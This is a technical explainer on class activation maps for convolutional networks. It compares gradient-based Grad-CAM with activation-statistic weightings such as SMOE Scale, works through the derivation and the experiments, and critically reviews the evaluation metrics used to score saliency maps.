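# Weighting CNN saliency maps by activation statistics instead of gradients

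## Feature maps, class activation maps and the statistics that can be taken from them

A convolutional neural network (CNN) classifies an image by applying many small filters to it, layer after layer. It outputs a score for each possible label but doesn't show which part of the image produced the score. A saliency map partly addresses this by rating how much each region of the image affects the network's output. The map is the same size as the image and is usually drawn over it as a heatmap.

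Class activation maps, a large family of saliency maps, are weighted sums of a network's intermediate outputs, or activations. Grad-CAM, the best-known member of the family, computes the weights from gradients, which measure how much a class score would change if an activation changed slightly. A smaller group of methods uses statistics of the activations themselves, such as their mean, their spread or the number that are zero. These methods need no backward pass through the network. *Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI* (Mundhenk, Chen and Friedland, 2019) gives this as a practical reason for preferring them, since a phone or a robot may lack the memory for a full backward pass. Their drawback is that activations alone are not tied to a particular class.

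### From an image to a stack of feature maps

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. A convolutional filter is a small block of weights, often 3 by 3 positions wide and as deep as its input. At each position on the input, the network multiplies the filter's weights by the values beneath them and puts the sum of the products in one cell of an output grid. ReLU (rectified linear unit) then sets every negative value in the grid to zero. The result is a feature map, which shows where the filter's pattern occurs in the image and how strongly. A layer with K filters has K feature maps, and the index k of a map is its channel.

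Convolution shrinks the grid slightly because the filter has to stay inside its edges. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of ten layers of 5 by 5 filters, which reduce an image 240 pixels wide to 200. Adding a border of zeros, called padding, prevents this loss. Most of the shrinkage in a modern network is deliberate. Designers either move the filter two positions at a time (a stride of 2) or add a pooling step, which replaces each small block of a feature map with its maximum or average, channel by channel.

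ResNet-50, a 50-layer network used in many of this field's experiments, halves the grid five times. Mundhenk and colleagues describe how an image 224 pixels wide passes through grids of 112, 56, 28, 14 and finally 7 positions a side. The number of channels grows as the grid shrinks. The last stage goes from 1,024 channels on a 14 by 14 grid to 2,048 on a 7 by 7 grid, according to the layer table in *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025), an astronomy paper built on this network. Each cell of the last grid corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels, and a saliency map made from that grid has only 49 values before any smoothing.

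Researchers accept the coarseness of deep layers because these layers capture high-level content, such as object parts. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) reason in *Grad-CAM* that the last convolutional layer offers the best compromise between this content and information about position in the image, and they found that their maps located objects progressively worse at shallower layers. The coarse grid may still make localization less accurate. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) removed the last layers of GoogLeNet, another classifier, so that its final grid was 14 by 14 instead of 7 by 7. The error in placing a box around the object fell from 60.09% to 56.40%, even though the error in naming the object rose from 31.9% to 35.0%. They attribute the original network's poorer boxes to its 7 by 7 grid. This is plausible, but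 they also added a new convolutional layer and trained the network further, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of grid size.

Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of channel k at row i and column j, on a grid of H rows and W columns with $Z = H \times W$ positions. The K values at position (i, j), one per channel, form an activation column. The class score $y^c$ is the network's output for class c before the final softmax step turns it into a probability.

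### The weighted sum and its two classic weights

A class activation map has the general form

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha^c_k A^k\right)$$

where $\alpha^c_k$ is the channel weight, a single number that multiplies the whole of feature map k. The sum is a grid of H by W values. Software then rescales it, usually to run from 0 to 1, and enlarges it to the size of the image by interpolation. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 methods papers, still use this form as the common template. Most papers, in their account, differ in how they estimate the weights, which layer they take the maps from and how they evaluate the result.

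The original method, CAM, works for networks that end in a particular way. After the last convolutional layer, global average pooling replaces each feature map by its spatial mean, and a single linear layer combines the K means into class scores with weights $w^c_k$. Leaving out a constant bias term, the class score is

$$y^c = \sum_k w^c_k \left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\right) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\left(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

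The second expression reorders the sums, which yields the map. Its inner bracket is the contribution of position (i, j) to the class score, and the score is the average of these contributions. CAM therefore sets $\alpha^c_k = w^c_k$. Zhou and colleagues used the bracket without the ReLU. A network that ends in several fully connected layers has no such weights, so they had to rebuild and retrain such networks to apply CAM, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points.

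Grad-CAM removes the need for surgery. Its channel weight is the gradient of the class score with respect to the feature map, averaged over all positions:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a layer has two channels on a 2 by 2 grid, and a backward pass for the class "dog" produces the gradients below.

| Position | Channel 1: activation | Channel 1: gradient | Channel 2: activation | Channel 2: gradient | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
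|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Top right | 0 | 0.2 | 3 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0.0 | 2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |

The four gradients of channel 1 average 0.3 and those of channel 2 average −0.2. The weighted sum at the top left is 0.3 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.0, and the other rows are calculated the same way. The map is bright at the top left, dimmer at the bottom left and dark on the right, where the only active channel has a negative weight for "dog".

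When Selvaraju and colleagues left out the final ReLU, the share of ImageNet images on which their box was wrong rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. They think this is because negative values tend to mark other objects in the picture.

For a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer gives the same map as CAM, apart from a constant factor and the ReLU. The derivative of $y^c$ with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is $w^c_k / Z$ at every position, so its average is also $w^c_k / Z$, and rescaling the map removes the constant $1/Z$. ResNet-50 is such a network, so comparing a method with Grad-CAM at ResNet-50's last convolutional layer also compares it with CAM, apart from the ReLU.

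### Three directions for a statistic

For each image, a layer's activations form a block with K channels and Z positions. An activation statistic is a number computed from activations alone. It can be computed across channels, positions or images, and this choice determines what it measures.

**Statistics over positions within one channel** reduce the Z values of one feature map to a single number, such as their mean, their standard deviation or their share of zeros. That number can replace Grad-CAM's averaged gradient as the channel weight in the general form above. In the toy layer, both channels have a spatial mean of 1.5, so a map weighted by means has the values 7.5 and 4.5 in the top row and 3 and 3 in the bottom row. Its brightest cell is the same as Grad-CAM's. But the top right cell, which Grad-CAM sets to zero, is the second brightest, because the mean doesn't reflect that channel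 2 lowers the "dog" score. A map of this kind is class-blind, meaning that it is the same for every class.

A statistic taken over the K channel values at one position, its activation column, gives a location score. The location scores of all positions form a map without weighting and summing the channels. SMOE Scale, the method of Mundhenk and colleagues, scores each position this way, using the mean and spread of its column.

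Over a dataset, the activations of one channel form a reference distribution. This distribution gives no map on its own, but it shows whether a value is high for that channel. Suppose that, across images, the spatial mean of channel 1 in the toy layer averages 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that of channel 2 averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. A spatial mean of 1.5 is then three standard deviations below average for channel 1 and four above average for channel 2.

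Papers often don't distinguish between these directions. Eshghi and colleagues, for example, sort methods by whether they use gradients, but don't subdivide the gradient-free group by the direction of the statistic. The difference is also easy to miss in small examples. In the toy layer, the plain average over channels gives location scores of 2.5, 1.5, 1 and 1, which equal the mean-weighted map divided by three only because both channels have the same mean. In a layer of 2,048 channels with very unequal means, a few strong channels can dominate the weighted map, while every channel still has equal weight in the average over channels.

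### Gradient-free methods that do not rest on statistics

The term "gradient-free" covers more than methods based on activation statistics. Eshghi and colleagues include methods based on principal components and clustering, as well as Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, which obtain their weights by running the network again. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) masks the input image with each feature map in turn and derives that map's weight from the resulting class score. Ablation-CAM removes a feature map and measures the effect on the class score.

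Methods that rerun the network once per feature map, such as Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, need 2,048 extra runs for a single image at the last layer of ResNet-50. *Cluster-CAM* (2023) lists a figure of 256 for both methods against 1 for Grad-CAM, apparently the number of passes each needed in its experiments. A spatial mean or a column's spread needs no extra runs because it can be computed from the forward pass that classified the image. But weights from reruns depend on the class score, so Score-CAM can draw different maps for "dog" and "cat", as Grad-CAM can, whereas a pure activation statistic gives the same map for both. Although Score-CAM and activation statistics both avoid gradients, evidence that Score-CAM beats Grad-CAM is therefore not evidence for activation statistics.

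### How researchers score a saliency map

There is no agreed test of a good map. Eshghi and colleagues still describe evaluation as fragmented in 2026 and avoid comparing figures from incompatible protocols. Some measures compare the map with what a person has marked in the image. Others track how the network's output changes when the image is altered.

The **pointing game** uses only the brightest point of the map. The point is a hit if it lies on an object of the right class, and the score is the share of hits, averaged over classes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced the game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* and allowed a margin of 15 pixels to avoid penalising coarse maps. In their tests on PASCAL VOC07, a standard set of photographs, a baseline that always points at the centre of the picture already scores 69.5%, compared with 80.8% for CAM. On COCO, whose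 scenes are more crowded, the baseline scores 27.7% and CAM 41.6%.

**Overlap with a mask** (or with a box) measures how well the map captures the object's extent. The evaluator keeps the part of the map above some threshold, 20% of the maximum for CAM and 15% for Grad-CAM in the original papers, and compares that region, or a box drawn around it, with the human annotation. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the two share divided by the area they cover together, and 0.5 is the usual pass mark. A variant without a threshold measures the share of the map's total value that falls inside the annotation. A baseline is also useful here, since *Generalizing GradCAM for Embedding Networks* (Bachhawat, 2024) found that on bird photographs a uniform map has 0.522 of its value inside the box.

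Methods can rank in opposite order on pointing and overlap tests. The contrastive version of Excitation Backprop, which subtracts the evidence for all other classes, scored highest in the pointing game of Zhang and colleagues but placed the box wrongly on 57.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 38.7% for the plain version. The contrastive version tends to mark only the most distinctive part of an object.

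Neither measure shows what caused the decision. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a network that recognises a car by the road beneath it, where a map that correctly highlights the road scores lower. Overlap on ImageNet is also a weak test of whether a map carries class information. Selvaraju and colleagues found that discarding the signs of the gradients slightly reduced their box error, from 59.65% to 58.19%, and remarked that most ImageNet images contain only one class. A map that ignores class can do well on such images.

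**Deletion** and **insertion** evaluate saliency maps without human annotations. Deletion removes pixels from the image, starting with the most salient, and plots the probability of the class as pixels are removed. If the map is good, the probability drops early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the most salient pixels first, so a larger area is better. Petsiuk and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with a constant value but began insertion from a heavily blurred image, because sharp-edged patches on a blank canvas can resemble objects (an oval patch may look like a balloon). *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that insertion also tests the network on inputs far from any real photograph and favours spread-out maps, whereas deletion favours sharp ones.

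**Average Drop** is a metric from *Grad-CAM++* (2017), a variant of Grad-CAM with finer gradient weights. The evaluator multiplies the image by the map, so that only the highlighted region remains visible, and records the percentage by which the network's confidence in the class falls. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 is a drop of 25%, and a rise counts as zero. The drops are averaged over many images, and a lower average is better. A companion metric, Average Increase, is the share of images on which confidence rises.

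A map can score well on Average Drop without being a good explanation, since a map that is bright everywhere hides none of the image. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) showed this with a mock method called Fake-CAM, which scored 0.15 where Grad-CAM scored 66.42 (lower is better). ADCC, a later measure, counters this by combining Average Drop with the map's coherence and complexity. Average Drop scores are also mainly useful for comparisons within one paper, because they vary widely between papers. Grad-CAM scored 46.56 in *Grad-CAM++*, 47.8 in tests by Wang and colleagues, who blanked half of each image, and 17.94 in *Cluster-CAM*.

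In deletion, insertion and Average Drop, blanked pixels create artefacts that were absent from the network's training data, and these may cause the fall in confidence. **ROAR** (remove and retrain) and **KAR** (keep and retrain) address this by retraining the network on the blanked images. ROAR blanks the most salient pixels across the whole dataset, retrains the network and measures its accuracy, with lower accuracy indicating a better map. KAR blanks the least salient pixels instead, so higher accuracy is better. Mundhenk and colleagues argue for using both. ROAR removes the top-ranked pixels as one block, so it can miss ranking errors within that block, while KAR, which may keep only the top 10%, exposes them. Both tests take a lot of computation because the network must be retrained for every method and every percentage. The retrained network also differs from the one that produced the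 map, so the tests measure where the useful information lies in the images more directly than they measure what the original network relied on.

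## Scoring each position by the spread of its activations across channels

The simplest location score is the mean of an activation column. For the position at row i and column j it is

$$m_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A^k_{ij}$$

which is high wherever the layer as a whole responds strongly. The mean can't separate a weak response in every channel from a strong response in a few. With four channels, the columns (2, 2, 2, 2) and (8, 0, 0, 0) both have a mean of 2, although in the second column one filter has matched its pattern strongly and the other three have not matched at all.

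Mundhenk and colleagues wanted the second kind of column to score higher. They assume that a position is informative in proportion to both the overall level of its activations and their variance, so that informative activations have "a sparse pattern with strong peaks". They present this as an intuition and rely on the experiments to support it. They also wanted a score that needs little enough computation to use while a network is still training.

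### From the gamma distribution to a formula

Activations after ReLU are never negative, and Mundhenk and colleagues model a column of them with the gamma distribution, a family of distributions over positive numbers. It has a shape parameter a and a scale parameter θ, and its density is

$$f(x) = \frac{x^{a-1}e^{-x/\theta}}{\Gamma(a)\,\theta^{a}}$$

The mean of this distribution is aθ and its variance is aθ², so the scale θ equals the variance divided by the mean. Among columns with the same mean, the one with more spread has the larger scale. If every value in a column doubles, the scale doubles too. The scale therefore combines the two properties they wanted, so they use its estimate as the position's score.

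Maximum likelihood estimation picks the parameters that make the observed values $x_1, \dots, x_K$ most probable. Let μ be the mean of the column. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to θ to zero gives

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\mu}{\hat a}$$

and doing the same for a, after substituting this value of θ, gives

$$\ln \hat a - \psi(\hat a) = s, \qquad s = \ln\mu - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln x_k$$

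where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of ln Γ. The number s measures spread on a log scale. It is zero if all values in the column are equal and positive otherwise, because the logarithm of a mean is never smaller than the mean of the logarithms. Economists know s as the mean log deviation and use it to measure inequality of incomes.

No simple formula gives the shape exactly. The approximation

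$$\hat a \approx \frac{3 - s + \sqrt{(s-3)^2 + 24s}}{12s}$$

comes within 1.5% of the answer, and repeated Newton steps then refine it. A program would have to do this separately for every position, of which the first grid of ResNet-50 has 12,544.

Mundhenk and colleagues avoid the iteration by observing that the estimated shape falls steadily as s rises. Its reciprocal, which multiplies the mean in the formula for the scale, therefore rises with s. They put s itself in place of the reciprocal and switch to binary logarithms, which gives SMOE Scale:

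$$\varphi(x) = \mu\left[\log_2\mu - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log_2 x_k\right] = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mu\,\log_2\frac{\mu}{x_k}$$

The score is the column mean times the average of log₂(mean/value). The paper compares it to conditional entropy, interpreting it as the mean activation times the information gained from learning the individual values behind the mean. The paper notes that activations are not probabilities, so the comparison is loose.

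### What order equivalence preserves

SMOE stands for "Saliency Map Order Equivalent". Two saliency maps are order equivalent if sorting the positions by value gives the same sequence in both. A mask of the top 10% then covers the same positions in both maps. Order-equivalent maps are interchangeable for tests such as ROAR and KAR, which use only the ranking. Any increasing function applied to the whole map preserves the order, so a program can leave such functions out to save time. Switching to binary logarithms also preserves the order, because it multiplies every score by about 1.44.

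Replacing the reciprocal of the shape with s can change how positions rank, because s is multiplied by the mean, which varies from position to position. The order is guaranteed to match that of the full estimate only for columns with equal means, although Mundhenk and colleagues call the two order equivalent. Suppose one column has a mean of 10 and s = 0.1, and another has a mean of 1.1 and s = 1. The full gamma estimate gives scales of about 1.9 and 1.8, so the first column ranks higher, but the products of mean and s are 1.0 and 1.1, which puts the second column first.

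Such reversals can only occur between two columns whose scores are within a factor of two of each other, because the reciprocal of the shape always lies between s and 2s. SMOE Scale is therefore closely related to the gamma scale but does not always rank columns in the same order. This does not affect the experiments, which test the simplified formula directly.

### Worked examples

The examples in the paper use columns of eight values in which two numbers alternate.

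| Alternating values | Mean | Standard deviation | SMOE Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.064 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.127 |
| 2 and 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.255 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.074 |
| 0.6125 and 1.8375 | 1.225 | 0.6125 | 0.254 |

For the values 1 and 2, the mean is 1.5 and its binary logarithm is 0.585. The logarithms of the values are 0 and 1, which average 0.5. The difference is 0.085, and multiplying it by the mean gives 0.127.

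For 2 and 3, the logarithm of the mean is 1.3219 and the average logarithm is 1.2925. Multiplying the difference, 0.0294, by the mean, 2.5, gives a score of 0.074. This column has a higher mean than the column of ones and twos and the same standard deviation, but its score is lower because 3 is only 1.5 times 2, while 2 is twice 1. SMOE Scale responds to ratios between activations, and adding the same amount to every channel shrinks those ratios.

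In the first three rows, doubling every value doubles the score but leaves the ratios unchanged. In the last row, one value is three times the other, and this larger ratio raises the score to that of 2 and 4, even though the mean is less than half as high.

### Zeros and the added constant

None of these columns contains a zero, but real columns usually do because of ReLU. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single zero would make the score infinite. Mundhenk and colleagues prevent this by adding 10⁻⁶ to every activation.

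The binary logarithm of 10⁻⁶ is about −19.9, so in a column with a mean of 1, each zero adds about 20 bits to the sum, whereas a channel at half the mean adds one bit. With a mean of 0.01, a zero still adds about 13 bits. If a share z of the channels is zero and the mean μ is near 1, the score is roughly 20zμ. Differences among the active channels change it only slightly.

The toy layer with two channels is an extreme case. Its activation columns are (4, 1) at the top left, (0, 3) at the top right, (2, 0) at the bottom left and (0, 2) at the bottom right. Their plain means are 2.5, 1.5, 1 and 1. SMOE Scale with the constant of 10⁻⁶ gives scores of 0.8, 14.6, 9.5 and 9.5. The top left position has the highest mean and is the brightest cell in Grad-CAM's map for "dog", but it has the lowest SMOE Scale score because both of its channels are active. In a layer with hundreds of channels, almost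 any column will contain some zeros, and the score will depend on how many.

The size of the constant can also change which position ranks higher. Mundhenk and colleagues give no results for other values, but the effect is easy to calculate for two columns of four channels:

| Column | Mean | Score with 10⁻⁶ | Score with 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 30.4 | 15.5 |
| (32, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 8.375 | 21.5 | 21.5 |

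With a constant of 10⁻⁶, the average logarithm of the first column is about −14.2, the difference from the logarithm of the mean is 15.2, and twice that is 30.4. With 10⁻³, each zero contributes half as many bits, so the score halves. The second column has no zeros, so its score barely moves. The two columns tie when the constant is about 6 × 10⁻⁵. The derivation gives no reason to prefer a constant on either side of that value. A network with activations on a different scale would have ties at other values.

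The zeros also weaken the link with the gamma distribution, which assigns no probability to an exact zero and so is a poor model of a column in which half the channels are zero. The formula still does roughly what its designers wanted, because a column with few active channels and a high mean is sparse, has strong peaks, and gets a high score. In practice, that score depends more on the number of zero channels than on a fitted scale parameter.

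### The comparison of nine statistics

The main evidence for SMOE Scale is a comparison with eight other statistics of the activation column. These included parameters and entropies (measures of how unpredictable the values are) of fitted normal, truncated normal, log-normal and gamma distributions, as well as two direct measures, Shannon and Rényi entropy. Mundhenk and colleagues dropped candidates whose maps looked very poor in an initial trial. They also left out the entropy of a normal distribution, because it rises with the standard deviation and so gives the same ranking as the standard deviation. They used activations before ReLU for the truncated normal distribution, which has its lower tail cut off, and activations after ReLU for every other statistic.

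They chose three datasets that should differ in how useful information is spread across the image. ImageNet photographs usually show an object in the foreground. Places contains scenes, where the background matters more. COWC (Cars Overhead With Context) contains overhead images in which the network must count up to 64 cars, so the evidence is small, sharply located and scattered.

For each dataset, the test started with a trained ResNet-50 and one of five layers, each the last at its grid size. The activations in that layer were set to zero at the positions its saliency map ruled out, and the weights after the mask were trained for another 25 epochs to adapt. This is a variant of KAR and ROAR, which blank pixels in the input image rather than activations inside the network. The part of the network that can adapt ranges from almost all of it, for a mask at the first layer, to only the final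 classifier, for a mask at the last.

The keeping test let through the top 2.5% of positions, which is about 314 positions at the first layer and one at the last. Mundhenk and colleagues describe the removal test as covering the 10% least salient pixels, but they probably mean that only those pixels remained. At the last layer, the removal test cut ImageNet accuracy to about 20%, and removing only 10% of the grid, or five of its 49 positions, could hardly do that.

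Random masks of the same size served as a baseline. Let $z_p$ be the accuracy with a random mask at layer p, $\kappa_p$ the accuracy in the keeping test and $\rho_p$ the accuracy in the removal test, all between 0 and 1. Each test has its own random baseline, so the difference score is

$$D = \sum_{p=1}^{5}\left(z^{\text{rem}}_p - \rho_p\right) + \sum_{p=1}^{5}\left(\kappa_p - z^{\text{keep}}_p\right)$$

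A statistic gains points when the network does worse than random on the positions rated least salient, and when it does better than random on those rated most salient. The table lists the published scores. Its last column gives the ImageNet score recalculated from the layer results in the paper's appendix.

| Statistic | ImageNet | Places | COWC | Average | ImageNet, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
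| SMOE Scale | 1.70 | 0.90 | 1.61 | 1.40 | 1.71 |
| Standard deviation | 1.64 | 0.83 | 1.61 | 1.36 | 1.64 |
| Truncated normal entropy | 1.56 | 0.77 | 1.64 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| Shannon entropy | 1.61 | 0.80 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 1.55 |
| Truncated normal standard deviation | 1.51 | 0.71 | 1.64 | 1.28 | 1.55 |
| Truncated normal mean | 1.38 | 0.67 | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.50 |
| Mean | 1.29 | 0.63 | 1.42 | 1.11 | 1.29 |
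| Log-normal entropy | 1.16 | 0.66 | 1.44 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Log-normal mean | 1.46 | 0.55 | 1.09 | 1.03 | 1.09 |

SMOE Scale comes first on average, followed by the standard deviation. The recalculated figures match the published ones for these two and for the plain mean, but differ clearly for several others, most of all the two log-normal statistics. With the recalculated figures, the top three by average stay the same, but the plain mean drops to eighth, behind log-normal entropy.

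SMOE Scale also ranks first when the results are combined using information gain, scoring 1.04 against 0.99 for the standard deviation and 0.79 for the mean. Mundhenk and colleagues particularly emphasize consistency. Across the 15 combinations of dataset and layer, SMOE Scale was in the top half 14 times and was the only statistic never in the bottom quarter.

SMOE Scale's lead over the standard deviation is small. The difference score adds up ten comparisons per dataset, so an average gap of 0.05 before rounding is half a percentage point of accuracy per comparison. The paper does not report how much results vary between training runs, and half a point could easily be within that variation. The gap of 0.29 between SMOE Scale and the mean, or about three points per comparison, is more convincing. The results are therefore better evidence that spread matters than that SMOE Scale is the best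 measure of it. The standard deviation is also simpler and needs no added constant.

### Results layer by layer

The ImageNet results for each layer show where these differences come from. The figures are percentage accuracies. Higher is better in the keeping test, and lower is better in the removal test.

| Grid | Keep: random | Keep: SMOE Scale | Keep: standard deviation | Keep: mean | Remove: random | Remove: SMOE Scale | Remove: standard deviation | Remove: mean |
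|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 | 66.42 | 56.61 | 51.84 | 53.21 | 73.48 | 44.48 | 45.78 | 52.66 |
| 56 × 56 | 61.28 | 50.69 | 50.73 | 40.34 | 72.41 | 44.81 | 42.74 | 64.10 |
| 28 × 28 | 50.67 | 51.25 | 50.72 | 50.88 | 68.90 | 36.35 | 36.17 | 37.85 |
| 14 × 14 | 40.81 | 46.40 | 46.16 | 46.85 | 64.63 | 33.88 | 34.41 | 34.15 |
| 7 × 7 | 42.98 | 63.00 | 62.82 | 62.56 | 66.04 | 21.15 | 22.88 | 19.19 |

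Almost all of SMOE Scale's score on ImageNet comes from the removal test, where its five results beat random by a total of 1.65. Its five keeping results add only 0.06. At the first two layers, keeping its top positions left the network about ten points less accurate than keeping random ones, and the large gain at the last layer, from 43% to 63%, barely makes up for these losses. On Places, SMOE Scale did worse than random on the keeping test at four of the five layers, which lowered its total score slightly. The keeping test added a substantial amount only on COWC, 0.37 out of 1.61.

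On ImageNet, all nine statistics, not just SMOE Scale, fell below the random mask in the keeping test at the first two layers. This is probably because neighbouring positions on a fine grid carry much the same information. A map whose top 2.5% of positions lie along a few strong edges keeps only a small part of the picture, whereas 314 random positions sample all of it. Mundhenk and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the random mask is hard to beat in the keeping test and easy to beat in the removal test, where the least salient positions tend to lie together in empty background. Either way, the results are much stronger evidence that SMOE Scale finds positions the network can do without than that it finds the most important positions in early layers.

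In the same table, almost all of SMOE Scale's advantage over the mean comes from the first two layers, which account for 0.412 of the total gap of 0.414 on ImageNet and 98% of the average gap over all three datasets. From the third layer onwards, the plain mean does about as well, and at the last layer on ImageNet it does slightly better in the removal test. Mundhenk and colleagues also observe that the statistics converge around the middle of the network, and suggest that deeper layers contain less noise. The share of silent channels may also contribute, because where that share is similar at every position, SMOE Scale is close to a constant times the mean and ranks positions in nearly the same order.

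The standard deviation falls furthest behind SMOE Scale at the first layer, where it kept 51.84% accuracy against 56.61%. This gap makes up about two thirds of SMOE Scale's lead on ImageNet, but both figures are below the 66.42% for a random map. Mundhenk and colleagues write that the standard deviation and truncated normal entropy are no better than a random map at this layer. They add that both statistics often highlight large areas of modest texture, and they show examples for the standard deviation. The two statistics do better in their appendix. By the difference score, the standard deviation beats random at the first layer by 0.13 on ImageNet, 0.04 on Places and 0.29 on COWC, compared with 0.19, 0.09 and 0.31 for SMOE Scale.

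Someone who draws a map from the last layer alone, as is usual with Grad-CAM, gains little from measuring spread and could use the mean instead. Spread matters for fine detail, which only the early layers can supply, and Mundhenk and colleagues designed SMOE Scale for maps that merge all five layers. The statistic takes about four operations per activation, and the first two layers account for 70% of the total. Computing it for all five layers takes between 9.2 and 37 million operations, depending on how many a logarithm takes, while classifying the image with ResNet-50 takes 3.8 billion.

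### Reuse on intensive-care data

A location score needs only the channel activations at each position, so it can be used on data other than images. In *Two-Step Interpretable Modeling of Intensive Care Acquired Infections*, Lancia, Varkila and colleagues (2023) applied SMOE Scale to a network that scores the risk of infection from time series. Their data covered 5,075 admissions to intensive care, in which 871 patients developed a first suspected infection. The network took 24 hours of five vital signs, recorded every minute, and a sixth series that marked missing values. Its five convolutional layers each had 128 filters that slid along the time axis.

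Adding that score to a conventional survival model raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.75. The AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is chance. Lancia and colleagues then wanted to know what information the network had extracted from the vital signs that the conventional model lacked.

SMOE Scale gives one value per time step, computed over the channels. It can therefore show which hours stand out but not which vital sign made them do so. To connect the hours to medicine, Lancia and colleagues selected the eight-hour stretch with the highest total saliency from each 24-hour record and averaged the vital signs within it. They checked each stretch for four conditions:

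- a fast heart rate, of at least 90 beats per minute
- low blood pressure, with a mean of 80 mmHg or less
- low oxygen saturation, of 95% or less
- fast breathing, of at least 24 breaths per minute

The presence or absence of each condition sorts the stretches into 16 groups. Lancia and colleagues trained separate networks for days 3, 7 and 10 of the stay and compared how the stretches were distributed across these groups in patients with and without an approaching infection. The two distributions did not differ significantly on day 3 (p = 0.21), but they did on day 7 (p = 0.0003) and day 10 (p = 10⁻¹⁰). Half of the infected samples on day 7 had a fast heart rate, and 70% of those on day 10 had fast breathing. Because these are recognised signs of the body's response to infection, Lancia and colleagues conclude that the most salient hours correspond to real medical conditions.

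The result is weaker evidence for SMOE Scale than it may appear. The test compares infected with uninfected patients within the selected hours, but the two groups may well differ in any eight hours of the day. Comparing the selected hours with randomly chosen stretches, or with the most recent eight hours, would show whether the selection adds anything. The p-values are also hard to interpret because they come from a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which depends on the order of the categories, and the 16 groups have no natural order. Finally, SMOE Scale is class-blind, so it selects hours with strong and sparse activations, whether these raised or lowered the risk score.

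The developers went on to combine the statistic with a class-specific method. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes FastCAM, which combines SMOE Scale maps with a class activation map such as Grad-CAM's. FastCAM's code is public and, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms, last changed in September 2020. Independent tests of SMOE Scale seem to be rare, and it is uncertain whether the 2019 ranking of the nine statistics would hold for networks other than ResNet-50.

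## Weighting each feature map by its own mean, sparsity or principal direction

SMOE Scale scores positions and treats all channels alike. The alternative keeps the weighted sum used in CAM and Grad-CAM but computes the channel weights $w_k$ from the feature maps themselves. It is hard to decide which feature maps should get a large weight, because a strong response may come from the main object or from a large background, and a rare one may come from a small object or from noise.

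Weighting by mean, sparsity or principal direction gives different results for a layer with two channels and three positions, where channel 1 has the activations (4, 4, 0) and channel 2 has (0, 0, 2).

| Weight | How to compute it | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Resulting map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | average activation | 2.67 | 0.67 | 10.7, 10.7, 1.3 |
| Maximum | largest activation | 4 | 2 | 16, 16, 4 |
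| Variance | mean squared distance from the mean | 3.56 | 0.89 | 14.2, 14.2, 1.8 |
| Entropy | evenness of the spread over positions, in bits | 1 | 0 | 4, 4, 0 |
| Non-zero share | fraction of positions above zero | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2.7, 2.7, 0.7 |
| Sparsity | log of the summed non-zero shares over the channel's own share | 0.41 | 1.10 | 1.6, 1.6, 2.2 |
| First singular vector | main direction of the whole layer | 1 | 0 | 4, 4, 0 |

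Only the sparsity weight makes the third position the brightest, because it gives channel 2 more weight for being active in just one place. The entropy and singular-vector weights leave channel 2 out. The activations alone are not enough to tell which map is right. If channel 1 responds to a brick wall and channel 2 to a bird in front of it, the sparsity weight gives the best map of the bird, but if channel 2 is noise, the same weight gives the worst map in the table.

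### Strength, spread and entropy

Weighting a channel by its spatial mean makes sense in a network that ends in global average pooling, because the mean is the number that the classifier receives from that channel. However, this method counts activation strength twice, once in the weight and once in the activations that the weight multiplies. A filter whose outputs are ten times larger than another's contributes a hundred times as much to the map, even if the next layer cancels the difference with smaller weights. The mean also increases with the area of the response, so a moderate response across the whole background can outweigh a strong response to a small object.

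Weighting by the maximum removes the penalty on small regions, since one strong match is enough. But the maximum depends on a single cell, so a filter that fires by accident at one position can get the same weight as one that matches a whole object.

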